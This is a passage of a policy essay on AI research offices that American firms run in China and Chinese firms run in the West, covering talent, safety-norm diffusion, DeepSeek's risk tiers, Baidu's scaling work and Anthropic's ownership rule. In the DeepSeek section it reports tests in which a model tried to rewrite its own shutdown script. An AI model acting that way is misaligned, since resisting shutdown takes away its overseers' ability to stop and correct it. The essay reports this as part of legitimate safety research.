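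*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the travel limits apply to founders, researchers and executives, but that it was unclear how officials decide who counts. Manus, which had moved from China to Singapore, is the clearest warning for anyone planning to relocate. In April the Chinese government told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus and stopped the company's co-founders from leaving China.

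The reported limits concern Chinese companies, and no public report says they cover staff at Microsoft's lab. They still affect researchers after a closure, because someone who leaves Microsoft for Alibaba may no longer be free to take a job in Vancouver two years later. If officials extended the limits to foreign employers, a company could no longer decide on its own to move its staff. A firm that might want to relocate people therefore has a reason to do it early and quietly.

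The limits could also backfire on China. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent. A student who expects to need permission to travel may prefer to start a career abroad or join a foreign lab that can offer a transfer.

### A comparison that would settle it

Counting famous alumni can't show who gained more, because nobody knows what those people would have done if the lab hadn't hired them. Microsoft could get much closer to an answer from its recruitment records. Each year, some candidates must have reached the last round of interviews and just missed a job. If they were similar to the people the lab hired, later differences between the two groups would mostly reflect the effect of working there.

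An independent researcher could then count how many years each group spent working for American and Chinese employers, and compare the papers, patents and companies they produced. If the people the lab hired spent more of their careers with American employers, that would support the offramp argument. If they mostly returned to Chinese companies and did better there than the candidates who had just missed out, the lab would have added to China's strength. Both could be true, and the researcher would then need to compare the sizes of the two effects.

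In economics, a "spillover" is the benefit that one organisation's research brings to others who haven't paid for it. Economists could measure it here by comparing Chinese companies before and after each hired its first researcher from the lab, alongside similar companies that hired equally qualified people from elsewhere. The main difficulty is that companies tend to hire well-known scientists when they are already growing, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the new recruit's effect.

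To measure its own gain, Microsoft would have to estimate what the Beijing research added to its products and what the same budget would have produced in Redmond or Cambridge. It may lack the data for this, since it told senators that it doesn't track AI spending by region. Comparing its gain with China's would still require a judgement about how much a trained researcher is worth to each country, because Microsoft's gain would be in dollars and China's largely in skill.

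## Whether the offices spread safety norms

Researchers who leave a lab may take safety habits with them as well as skills. If they do, an American lab in Beijing could make Chinese AI safer. That would help both countries, because a poorly tested model can do harm abroad.

According to the argument, a company follows the same testing practices and review rules wherever it does research, and its staff get used to them and form professional ties with colleagues abroad. When some of them move to Chinese companies and universities, their new employers become more careful about AI than they would otherwise have been. This last step is the hardest to show, because concern about AI's dangers has grown in many countries since 2023.

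| What would have to be true | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The company had good safety practices while these people worked there | Dated rules, and projects that reviewers changed or stopped |
| The office abroad followed them | Reviews of the office's own projects, as strict as those at headquarters |
| Former staff used them in later jobs | Tests or review boards that they set up and trace to their old employer |
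| Chinese organisations would not have adopted them as soon anyway | Slower adoption at similar organisations that hired no former staff |

The American developers with the strongest safeguards had no office in China through which to share them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a trip in July 2026, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead over China in model safety. Anthropic sponsored the episode, but the two separate evaluators cited in it, one of them in China, rank the companies in much the same order. Nearly all the evidence on whether offices spread safety norms comes from Microsoft, as it does for the earlier questions.

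### Microsoft's rules and research in Beijing

Microsoft's company-wide rules on responsible AI took shape after 2016. By then, hundreds of the Beijing lab's former members already worked at Chinese technology companies, so they can't have learned the rules at the lab. There is also no public record of reviewers changing or stopping a project in Beijing because of the rules.

The clearest sign that Microsoft has tightened standards at the Beijing lab is its stated ban on partners linked to China's military. The ban followed public criticism of papers the lab wrote with a military university.

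The lab has also studied AI's effects on society. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, it held a workshop for experts in computer science, psychology, sociology and law. Microsoft's *Societal AI* describes the workshop as part of the company's commitment to responsible AI and traces later collaborations to it, including the Value Compass project. Microsoft lists further events in Beijing in July and November 2024 and one online in May 2026. Microsoft Research Asia asks, among other questions, how regulation should change to govern AI responsibly and encourage countries to cooperate.

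Microsoft says one of the workshops took place in its Beijing building and aimed to bring the lab's staff closer to outside researchers. This is fairly good evidence that an American company gave people in China a place to discuss AI's social effects, but it doesn't show that any Chinese developer tested a model differently afterwards.

### Two former leaders of the lab

The most prominent former staff working on AI safety are Zhang Yaqin (often written Ya-Qin Zhang) and Zhang Hongjiang. Zhang Yaqin ran the Beijing lab from 2000 and left Microsoft in 2014 to become president of Baidu. He now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Zhang Hongjiang, a founding member of the lab, left Microsoft in 2011 to run Kingsoft and later founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre.

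Both have taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements about extreme risks. Zhang Yaqin convened the first, near Oxford in October 2023, with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, three leading computer scientists. Zhang said there that it was "crucial for governments and AI corporations to invest heavily" in safety research, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

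The series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists both men as signatories of the first three statements. The second, agreed in Beijing in March 2024, called for bans on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human control, seek power or deceive its creators. It also called for bans on AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The scientists presented these "red lines" to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day. Zhang Yaqin was still taking part in 2026, when participants at the fifth meeting, in London, warned about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

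The statements may have had some effect on policy. Zhang Yaqin said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used them as a "critical and credible source of references". But he helped found the series and has an interest in its success, and he didn't name a law or rule that resulted from them.

Microsoft's lab probably does not explain much of this. Zhang Yaqin joined the first dialogue nine years after leaving the company, and Zhang Hongjiang twelve years after. According to Microsoft, the lab's founding director, Kai-Fu Lee, described its long-term aim when it opened as enabling computers to "see, listen, speak and learn". The lab did not study how to keep powerful AI under control. Both men had also studied and worked in the West before joining Microsoft.

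The jobs they held later are a better explanation. The dialogues' page lists one as a Tsinghua dean and former president of Baidu and the other as founding chairman of the Beijing academy, without mentioning Microsoft. Those jobs gave them access to Chinese officials and gave foreign scientists a reason to seek them out. The lab may have helped them get the jobs, but so did their own talent and the growth of Chinese technology companies.

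The lab also had about 7,000 alumni by 2019, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China*. With that many, a few would probably be in any prominent group of Chinese AI scientists, even one unrelated to safety.

### How safety ideas reached China without an office

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives a different account of how the ideas spread. Some Chinese scientists worried about catastrophic risks by the late 2010s, and in 2021 a science ministry document called for AI to remain under human control. Chinese experts signed international statements in 2023, and that November China joined the United States and other governments at a safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China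 AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build the association: Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, the former diplomat Fu Ying and the AI researcher Zeng Yi. None of them built a career at Microsoft. Zhang Yaqin appears in the account as a senior adviser to an international scientific report on AI safety, and Zhang Hongjiang's academy belongs to the association. At the academy's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists publicly welcomed the idea of a Chinese safety institute. Former Microsoft people therefore helped, but the process would probably have gone ahead without them.

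Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the AI safety dialogues with a Cold War precedent, the scientists' conferences that won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their work on arms control. Those scientists came from rival countries and had no employer in common.

Companies' written safety promises also spread between countries without an office. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set limits on dangerous capabilities and plan what to do if a model crossed them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer of frontier models to sign. Its chief executive had signed the Beijing dialogue's statement two months earlier, so the dialogues may have had some influence. The company may also have joined both because its leaders already cared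 about AI safety.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments organised by a think tank under China's industry ministry. They promised to have testers look for severe threats, to be open about what their models can and can't do, and to set up internal safety structures. Singer found that some of the wording was identical to the Seoul text and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese commitments directly. The Chinese version said more about data security and open-source models but, unlike the Seoul text, didn't centre on fixed limits for dangerous capabilities.

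Fixed limits came later, through a Chinese framework for managing the risks of frontier models, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published in 2025. DeepSeek's policy, issued on 3 December 2026, refers to red lines from the framework's second version, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

Chinese researchers also read Western safety work directly. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution reports that at the July 2026 launch of a safety centre at Tsinghua, speakers named organisations in Berkeley and London as models, and slides credited American and British groups with earlier work. The podcast's host also heard privately that one large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to summarise American safety discussions every day. The host gave no names, so the claim is anecdotal, but it is plausible because most of the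 material is free online.

### What Chinese developers publish on safety

Chinese safety research has grown from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 by mid-2026, according to Concordia AI's count, cited by The Cognitive Revolution. But Chinese companies rarely publish safety results for their own models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine had results available by launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026).

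The Cognitive Revolution gives a more favorable figure, reporting that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. Both figures can be right, because a company that publishes results for one model may release dozens without any. The count of 857 also starts in 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests, and companies may also test privately. Even so, nine results by launch is very few for an industry whose leading companies promised openness in 2024.

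By mid-2026, no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had published the risk framework it had promised, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The host's best guess is that Chinese companies see setting standards as the government's job. If so, someone who learned to write company safety rules at Microsoft might have little use for that skill at a Chinese employer.

DeepSeek's policy is therefore a real change. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sorts unreleased models into three tiers:

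| Tier | How capable the model is | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model whose weights anyone can download | A safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that level, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis, measures to reduce the risks, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and an assessment showing a sufficient margin below the red lines |

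Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) says the committee will have at least seven members, drawn from teams including management, security, law and product development. Before openly releasing a model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights don't get them. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the filters and 12 percent with them.

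The tiers depend on what other companies have released, which is a weakness. If a competitor publishes the weights of a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek could reply that a model adds little danger when people can already download a stronger one. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that AI companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

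Other recent signs are mixed. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in autumn 2026 that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that the Kimi models had new limits on cyberattacks. ByteDance has created a top-level department for AI data and safety, but according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it grew out of a data team and spends much of its effort preparing training data.

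None of these developments has a documented link to an American research office, though former Microsoft employees may well have worked on some of them.

### Influence in the other direction

Critics can argue that employing researchers in China also exposes an American company to Chinese norms. Microsoft has complied with Chinese censorship rules, and a company with hundreds of researchers in Beijing has more to lose by offending the government than one that only publishes papers there.

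The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for political control of information as well as for preventing accidents. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of obeying the rules and that regulators focused mainly on controlling content. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* likewise reports that a substantial part of the official tests covers safety as the Communist Party understands it. An American lab that helped a Chinese partner pass those tests might improve both the partner's protection against misuse and its censorship.

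Research can also help the authorities. The Christian Science Monitor reported that WeChat had begun using software that reads text inside images to delete pictures containing sensitive words. Until then, people had used images to get round the censors. The lab's face-analysis work with the military university raises a similar concern.

Open debate about harmful uses of facial recognition is much harder in China than in the United States. In 2019 dozens of AI researchers, including a former Amazon employee, publicly urged Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to American police. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, told The Christian Science Monitor that for AI scientists in China, the topic of facial recognition's use against minorities was "completely off limits". Even if a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing lab had learned from American colleagues how to object to a harmful project, they might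 not have been able to do so safely.

Ding also thought there was more dissent in China than outsiders could see. In March 2019 Chinese programmers used GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, to protest against working from nine to nine, six days a week. Dozens of Microsoft employees signed a petition asking the company to keep the site open even if Beijing objected. This is a good example of professional ties across the border, but it concerned working hours and depended more on a website than on a research lab.

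Despite the limits on debate, Chinese scientists can openly discuss the risk of losing control of AI. In September 2026 the Chinese standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* under the guidance of the internet regulator. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its development could outrun human control. Some officials give this risk lower priority, however. According to AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank recently ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low concern because it seemed unlikely soon.

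An American lab in Beijing could therefore help spread methods for testing whether a model resists shutdown or helps make a weapon. It is much less likely to spread the habit of questioning how the state uses AI, which is what Senator Hawley and other critics of the Chinese government's human rights record care about most.

### A study that would give a better answer

The evidence that these offices spread safety norms consists mainly of some workshops and the later careers of two well-known men. A researcher could get better evidence fairly easily by matching names from the lab's past publications against Concordia AI's database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. This would show whether former lab staff write about safety more often than scientists of the same age and field who started their careers at Chinese companies. The comparison should leave out people who worked on safety before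 joining the lab.

A higher rate would not prove that the lab caused it, because people who choose an American employer may already be more interested in Western debates. Researchers could run a stronger test by checking whether Chinese companies that hired a team leader from the lab then began publishing safety tests sooner than similar companies. With only 31 releases, they would have to wait for more or use internal records.

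Microsoft could publish how many of the Beijing lab's projects went through a responsible AI review each year, and how many the reviewers changed or stopped. Researchers could also interview former staff about which habits they kept in later jobs. They should include people who now live outside China, since those still there may not feel free to say which projects troubled them.

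## Chinese firms' research offices in the West

American critics of these offices generally fear that knowledge goes to China whether the lab is American or Chinese. They worry that former staff of Microsoft's Beijing lab take it to Chinese companies, and that staff of Chinese-owned labs send their work to headquarters. Few of them think a Chinese lab in California helps the United States, although it should if an American lab in Beijing helps China because knowledge leaks into the host country.

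Both fears could be justified. Knowledge may flow mainly towards the country that has less of it, which in 1998 was clearly China. Or the Chinese government may have a hold over people in China and Chinese companies abroad that the American government can't match. The history of Baidu's lab in Silicon Valley supports neither explanation very well.

### Baidu's lab in Silicon Valley

Baidu opened a small lab in Silicon Valley in 2013. MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014) reported that Yong Liu, who joined the lab as a director of partnerships, found that all of its roughly 30 senior engineers and scientists were Chinese. Baidu's leaders agreed that this was a weakness, since they wanted the best researchers from everywhere.

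On 16 May 2014 Baidu opened a larger centre in Sunnyvale, near Google's headquarters, and put Andrew Ng in charge of all its research, including two labs in Beijing (Baidu, 2014). Ng had founded Google's deep learning team. Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on the lab and a development office on the same floor. The centre was to have a staff of 200, according to Time, and Ng wanted 70 researchers and engineers in the lab by the end of 2015.

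Baidu hired Ng in large part for his reputation. At a conference that June, some foreign researchers said they had started following the company closely only when Ng joined. Adam Coates, who had worked with Ng at Stanford for years, became the lab's director, and Bryan Catanzaro joined from the chip-maker Nvidia. Ng wanted Baidu's research to be "a little bit porous", sharing ideas with outside researchers and programmers.

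### What Deep Speech 2 showed

The lab's best-known work is a speech recognition system described in *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, December 2015). Older systems passed a recording through a series of separately engineered parts. Deep Speech 2 replaced most of those parts with one neural network, which learned to turn sound into English letters or Chinese characters. The same design worked for both languages with few changes.

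The team tested how much more training data would help. They trained the same network on random samples of their English recordings and measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words it got wrong:

| Hours of training speech | Error on ordinary recordings | Error on noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
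| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

Amodei and colleagues summed this up as a power law, in which error falls by about 40 percent each time the data grows tenfold. Error is then proportional to h^−0.22, where h is the hours of speech, because 10^−0.22 is about 0.6. The fit is rough, since error on ordinary recordings fell by 53 percent over the first tenfold increase and 39 percent over the second. If the 40 percent rule held, 120,000 hours would reduce error to about 5 percent.

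A rule like this lets a company estimate the benefit of more data before buying it. It also implies that each further improvement of the same proportion requires ten times as much data as the last.

Enlarging the network from 18 million to 100 million parameters, without changing its type, also cut the error from 10.59 to 7.78 percent. The work needed a lot of computing, so the team rewrote much of the training software and ran it seven times faster than their previous system. A training run that would have taken three to six weeks on one graphics chip took three to five days on 8 or 16 of them.

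The finished system made fewer errors than paid human transcribers on three of four test sets of people reading aloud. On recordings with real background noise, it made nearly twice as many errors as the humans.

Baidu supplied all 9,400 hours of the Mandarin training speech and about 8,600 of the 11,940 hours of English. It could also use the result at home, because the team adapted the Mandarin system to run quickly on the company's production servers.

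### Who gained from the Baidu lab

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, joined the lab in late 2014 as a newcomer to AI. He is listed first among the paper's 34 authors only because the list is alphabetical. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he recalled noticing that the speech models improved with more data, more layers and longer training. He said he "didn't measure things precisely in those days" and thought at first that the pattern might be peculiar to speech. By the time early results from OpenAI's GPT models convinced him that it would hold for language, he had moved to OpenAI. In early 2020 he and his colleagues there published measurements of the pattern in language models.

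Baidu had already published a more general version. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., December 2017) reported power laws in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. More than two years before OpenAI's paper, a Chinese company had published the idea that later justified spending billions of dollars on training, though OpenAI and then Anthropic did far more with it.

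Baidu does not deserve the credit for their success. Amodei said that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, held similar views, perhaps earlier, and other people were reaching the same conclusion. But the case does not fit the assumption that a Chinese lab in California mainly carries American knowledge to China. Baidu's lab paid American researchers to work on an important problem, gave them data and computing power, and published the results, and several of the researchers then left.

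Ng resigned in March 2017, less than three years after joining. According to Quartz, Baidu's AI group had by then grown to about 1,300 people, including 300 in its research organisation. The company announced a second Silicon Valley research site the same month, so it still intended to hire there (Caixin, *Baidu Set to Open Second AI Lab in Silicon Valley*, 2017). It also put its research groups under Haifeng Wang, one of its senior scientists (TechNode, 2017). Coates had left by September (SiliconANGLE, *Baidu loses the director of its Silicon Valley AI lab*, 2017).

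The research continued for a while. The listing for *Reaching Beyond Human Accuracy with AI Datacenters* (Diamos, 2019) shows that Greg Diamos, a co-author of both papers, was still presenting work on scaling for Baidu that year. The lab's later history is poorly documented.

### ByteDance's Seed

ByteDance's model-building group, Seed, is recruiting in a very different political climate. In February 2026 it was advertising nearly 100 jobs in San Jose, Los Angeles and Seattle, according to Bloomberg Government's *ByteDance Building Out Artificial Intelligence Team in US* (2026). The full report, which The Star published as *ByteDance building out artificial intelligence team in US*, lists work on text, image and video generation, and on scientific models for discovering drugs. One project, Seed Edge, aims to build general models with "human-like learning abilities". Other recruits would be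 "producing international data" for ByteDance's language models.

The adverts appeared weeks after ByteDance completed a deal to sell parts of TikTok's American business to non-Chinese owners. The deal was meant to settle long-running worries about TikTok's data and recommendations, but ByteDance still owns Seed.

Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told Bloomberg that ByteDance had vast computing power, data and money, as well as explicit support from the Communist Party. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, had told a hearing in December that whoever attracted the best talent, chips and algorithms would win the AI race. These are reasons to see ByteDance as a strong competitor, but neither man accused its American labs of theft.

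ByteDance did not answer Bloomberg's questions about the jobs. When Hollywood studios complained about its video model Seedance 2.0, the company said that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards.

Seedance also drew a response from the Senate. A letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn called the model a direct threat to American intellectual property but did not target the people building AI in San Jose. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a long report on Chinese models, which found that American firms were helping to supply the models' training data. ByteDance's advert for people to produce data suggests that it produces some of its training data itself. The report recommends building American alternatives, tracking which models are in use and punishing illicit extraction. No known action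 by Congress or a regulator has specifically targeted Seed's American labs.

In October, Seed set up an Alignment & Preparedness team and began looking for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Seed promised the researchers computing power comparable to what its frontier-model teams get, and said it would seek independent testing. A state-backed Chinese newspaper called the team the first separate safety and alignment department at a Chinese frontier lab.

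Recruiting safety researchers to Seed's San Jose office is a more direct way for safety norms to reach a Chinese developer than anything Microsoft's Beijing lab is known to have done. A researcher who moves there from an American company would work on ByteDance's own models, under the managers who decide whether to release them. So far, though, ByteDance is still only recruiting. A team of ten would be small for a company of its size, and nobody outside the company knows whether the team will be able to delay a release.

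### Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba

Futurewei is the US research arm of Huawei, which the United States has blacklisted. The office is in Santa Clara, California, was founded in 2001 and has about 400 employees, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia and a Huawei subsidiary shared a building*. It works on communications technology generally, so it is only partly an AI lab.

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so anyone sending the company technology covered by American export rules needs a licence. Futurewei's staff could then no longer freely send unpublished technical work to Huawei, their parent company. Within weeks, Huawei laid off more than 600 people at Futurewei. Futurewei has since concentrated on open-source software and technical standards, where published work doesn't need a licence.

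In 2025, the House Select Committee on China objected that open-source projects gave Huawei a way to get Chinese-controlled operating systems adopted worldwide, and that Futurewei, a Huawei affiliate, had shared a Silicon Valley site with Nvidia for a decade. Futurewei had held the main lease on three of the buildings, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Panel Probes Huawei Affiliate's Presence on Nvidia Campus* (2025). Nvidia said its own operations were kept separate. Sharing a site makes it easier to meet a rival's engineers, but it is weak evidence of spying.

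Futurewei gave the committee documents showing that Huawei owned all of the company, funded it and appointed its directors. At least ten employees, mostly patent and legal staff, also worked for Huawei. In March 2026 the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat asked four government bodies to treat Futurewei the same way as Huawei. They said their concern was the security risk, not whether Futurewei had broken the law. A company that has followed the rules by publishing its work could change little in response, short of being sold.

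Less is known about the other two companies, Tencent and Alibaba. Tencent hired Dong Yu, a speech researcher from Microsoft, to run its lab near Seattle, an example of a Chinese company using an American office to recruit from a neighbouring firm. The Pentagon has put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies (Han, *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi to China military-linked firms*). It added Alibaba in June 2026, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The listing mainly affects business with the Defense Department. It doesn't stop either company from running a lab or employing Americans, though it probably makes some candidates hesitate.

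Canada and Britain have relied more on research-security rules, which govern universities and acquisitions. Since 2024 Canada has refused federal grants for sensitive research if anyone on the project is affiliated with a listed foreign institution tied to military or security agencies. The list includes China's National University of Defense Technology, whose scholars wrote papers with Microsoft's Beijing lab. Huawei's AI researchers in Canada don't need federal grants, so the policy barely affects the company's own labs. Huawei lost more when universities stopped working with it. The University of Waterloo, for example, said in 2023 that it would end its research partnership with the company.

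Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since 2022, requires buyers to notify the government before taking over companies in certain fields, including AI. Huawei could still hire a machine-learning team in London without buying a company. Rules written for grants and takeovers therefore do not cover a research office's main activity, which is employing people.

### How the risks differ

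For the American government, the most obvious risk is that a Chinese lab will hire people who know how American companies train their models. According to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*, Seed recruited Wu Yonghui in February 2025 to lead foundation research and report directly to ByteDance's chief executive. Wu had spent 17 years at Google. Someone with that experience can legally use what they have learned over the years about which experiments are worth running.

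Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told a House committee that American companies' trade secrets are also hard to guard because a broad pool of engineers, researchers and support staff has to know them (Mahmood, 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). His testimony dealt with spies inside American companies. But a Chinese employer a few miles away gives an engineer a reason to take secrets, and the engineer could join it without moving.

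Export rules also don't generally prevent a Chinese-owned lab in San Jose from renting chips in an American data centre. The lab could train a model there and, under the present rules on weights, probably send it to Beijing without a licence. This gap matters less than it did. FDD said in July that Beijing had reportedly allowed ByteDance and Alibaba to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip far better than any Chinese one, under eased American rules.

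Export law covers controlled technology, but staff can share general know-how with headquarters on video calls without a license. If ByteDance's Seed team in San Jose develops a better training method, the company will expect to use it everywhere.

ByteDance has worries similar to Microsoft's in Beijing. American investigators can get a warrant to search its American offices, and courts can order it to hand over files stored there. ByteDance would have a better chance of fighting such an order than Microsoft would in China, but that would not reassure a Chinese official who thinks the company's best unpublished work should never have been in California.

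Losing staff is a more ordinary problem, and the Chinese company is probably worse off in this respect. California law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable, so an engineer can leave Seed and go straight to OpenAI. The Chinese government can tell AI researchers in Beijing to ask before travelling, but it can't easily stop researchers in California from changing jobs. Baidu hired Amodei when he was new to the field, and he left after about a year.

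### Anthropic's ownership rule

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms of service to exclude companies controlled by owners in places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place, "regardless of where they operate". Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the change as the first such limit by an American AI company.

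Anthropic had already refused to serve China itself. The new rule closed a route that Chinese companies had been using, which was to sign up through subsidiaries in other countries. OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies it could affect. Applied to labs that have come up before, it works like this:

| Lab | Owner's headquarters | Can its staff use Claude for work under Anthropic's terms? |
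|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Beijing | United States | No, because of where the lab is |
| Microsoft, Vancouver | United States | Yes |
| ByteDance Seed, Beijing | China | No, on both grounds |
| ByteDance Seed, San Jose | China | No, because of who owns the lab |

Microsoft can therefore give a researcher access by moving them from Beijing to Vancouver, but ByteDance can't give its researchers access by moving them, whatever the destination. Owning a San Jose office through a Singapore holding company wouldn't help a Beijing parent either, because indirect ownership counts.

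The 50 percent test depends on where the owning company is headquartered, not on its shareholders' nationality. ByteDance has said that international investors hold about 60 percent of its shares, but its American labs belong to a company run from Beijing, so they are excluded. A start-up in which Tencent held 40 percent would pass the 50 percent test but might fail the broader one if Tencent controlled it in some other way.

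Anthropic's reason is that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help intelligence agencies, and that the company's staff find this hard to resist wherever they work and whatever they want. Anthropic also feared that such customers could use its models to train their own. The argument about control is a good one, because headquarters can tell an engineer in San Jose to upload their work and dismiss them if they refuse, even if they are an American citizen with no relatives in China.

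But the rule treats a ByteDance safety researcher who wants to compare Claude's behaviour with Seed's the same as someone trying to copy Claude. It also works only if customers are honest about who owns them or Anthropic finds out. It covers only Anthropic's models, and ByteDance has bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft.

Some American officials have come to the same view about chips. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, argued in 2026 that a Chinese company "anywhere in the world" is subject to China's security laws and should never get chips that its parent can't legally buy. By August, he was thanking the Commerce Department for clarifying that licensing requirements for such companies apply worldwide (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Opening a lab in a friendly country now does much less to help a Chinese firm get round American restrictions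 than it did when Baidu went to Sunnyvale.

### The case for allowing these labs

The economic benefit of these offices is modest. A hundred well-paid jobs help the people who get them but make little difference to the American AI industry, which can probably employ most of the same people anyway.

A better argument is that, without a Chinese lab in California, the same researcher might work in Beijing. In November 2016 Baidu's chief executive urged immigrants in Silicon Valley to avoid Donald Trump and come to China, according to a headline in Fortune. A researcher who goes takes everything they know to China and may settle there, while American employers can still easily hire one who joins Baidu in Sunnyvale. Such people may soon leave, as Ng, Coates and Amodei did, but those are a few famous cases, and none of the three was likely to move to Beijing. The argument is more convincing for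 Chinese-born researchers who are undecided about where to work, but nobody has published figures on where Seed's American staff worked before or went afterwards.

The House committee on China also heard at a hearing in April 2026 that American immigration and research policies could be holding back innovation, Quaggin reported in *China willing to 'buy' or 'steal' US tech to get ahead*. A ban on Chinese labs would not help researchers who can't get a visa through an American employer to obtain one. At another hearing in June, some witnesses cautioned against broad anti-China measures, according to Magnier (2026) in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*. Senator Hawley's bill would be such a measure, since it would make it an offence for any American citizen or permanent resident to do AI research for Seed.

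The US government can also see more of a lab on its own territory. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology companies refused to meet advisers to Congress who visited China in 2026, while Futurewei, in California, handed over documents about its ownership, budget and staff. If the United States expelled every Chinese lab, it would lose this access, and the parent companies would continue their research beyond the reach of American subpoenas.

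The government learned little from Futurewei beyond who owned and paid for it, which was no secret. For Seed, it would be more useful to know which models the American staff help to train, where those models run and what gets sent to Beijing. Congress could require Chinese-owned labs to report this every year as a condition of operating. ByteDance might refuse and close the labs, but it would then have to persuade its staff to move to Singapore or China, and many of them could get another job in San Jose.

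## Why several offices closed

Google, IBM and Amazon have each closed an AI research office in China, though no law has required an American company to do so. People who want the remaining offices shut can cite these closures as a sign that the companies judged the risk too high. That inference is fair only if the companies acted mainly for security or political reasons rather than to save money.

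People usually offer five explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Political pressure | Officials attack the lab before it closes, and the company keeps similar labs in friendly countries |
| Legal limits on useful work | A new rule comes first, and the teams it affects most are the first to go |
| Cost cutting | The company cuts staff in many places at once, or moves the work somewhere cheaper |
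| A shrinking Chinese market | Sales in China fall first, and other offices there close too |
| Loss of staff to local firms | Researchers leave before the decision, and the company struggles to replace them |

The explanations for the closures overlap, because a government can shrink a foreign company's market or pass a law that limits its lab. Often the most we can learn is which pressure acted most directly.

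### Google

Google has never publicly explained why it disbanded its Beijing centre, and it doesn't seem to have announced the decision at the time. In the note it later added to Li's post, Google dates the closure to two years after the launch, around the end of 2019.

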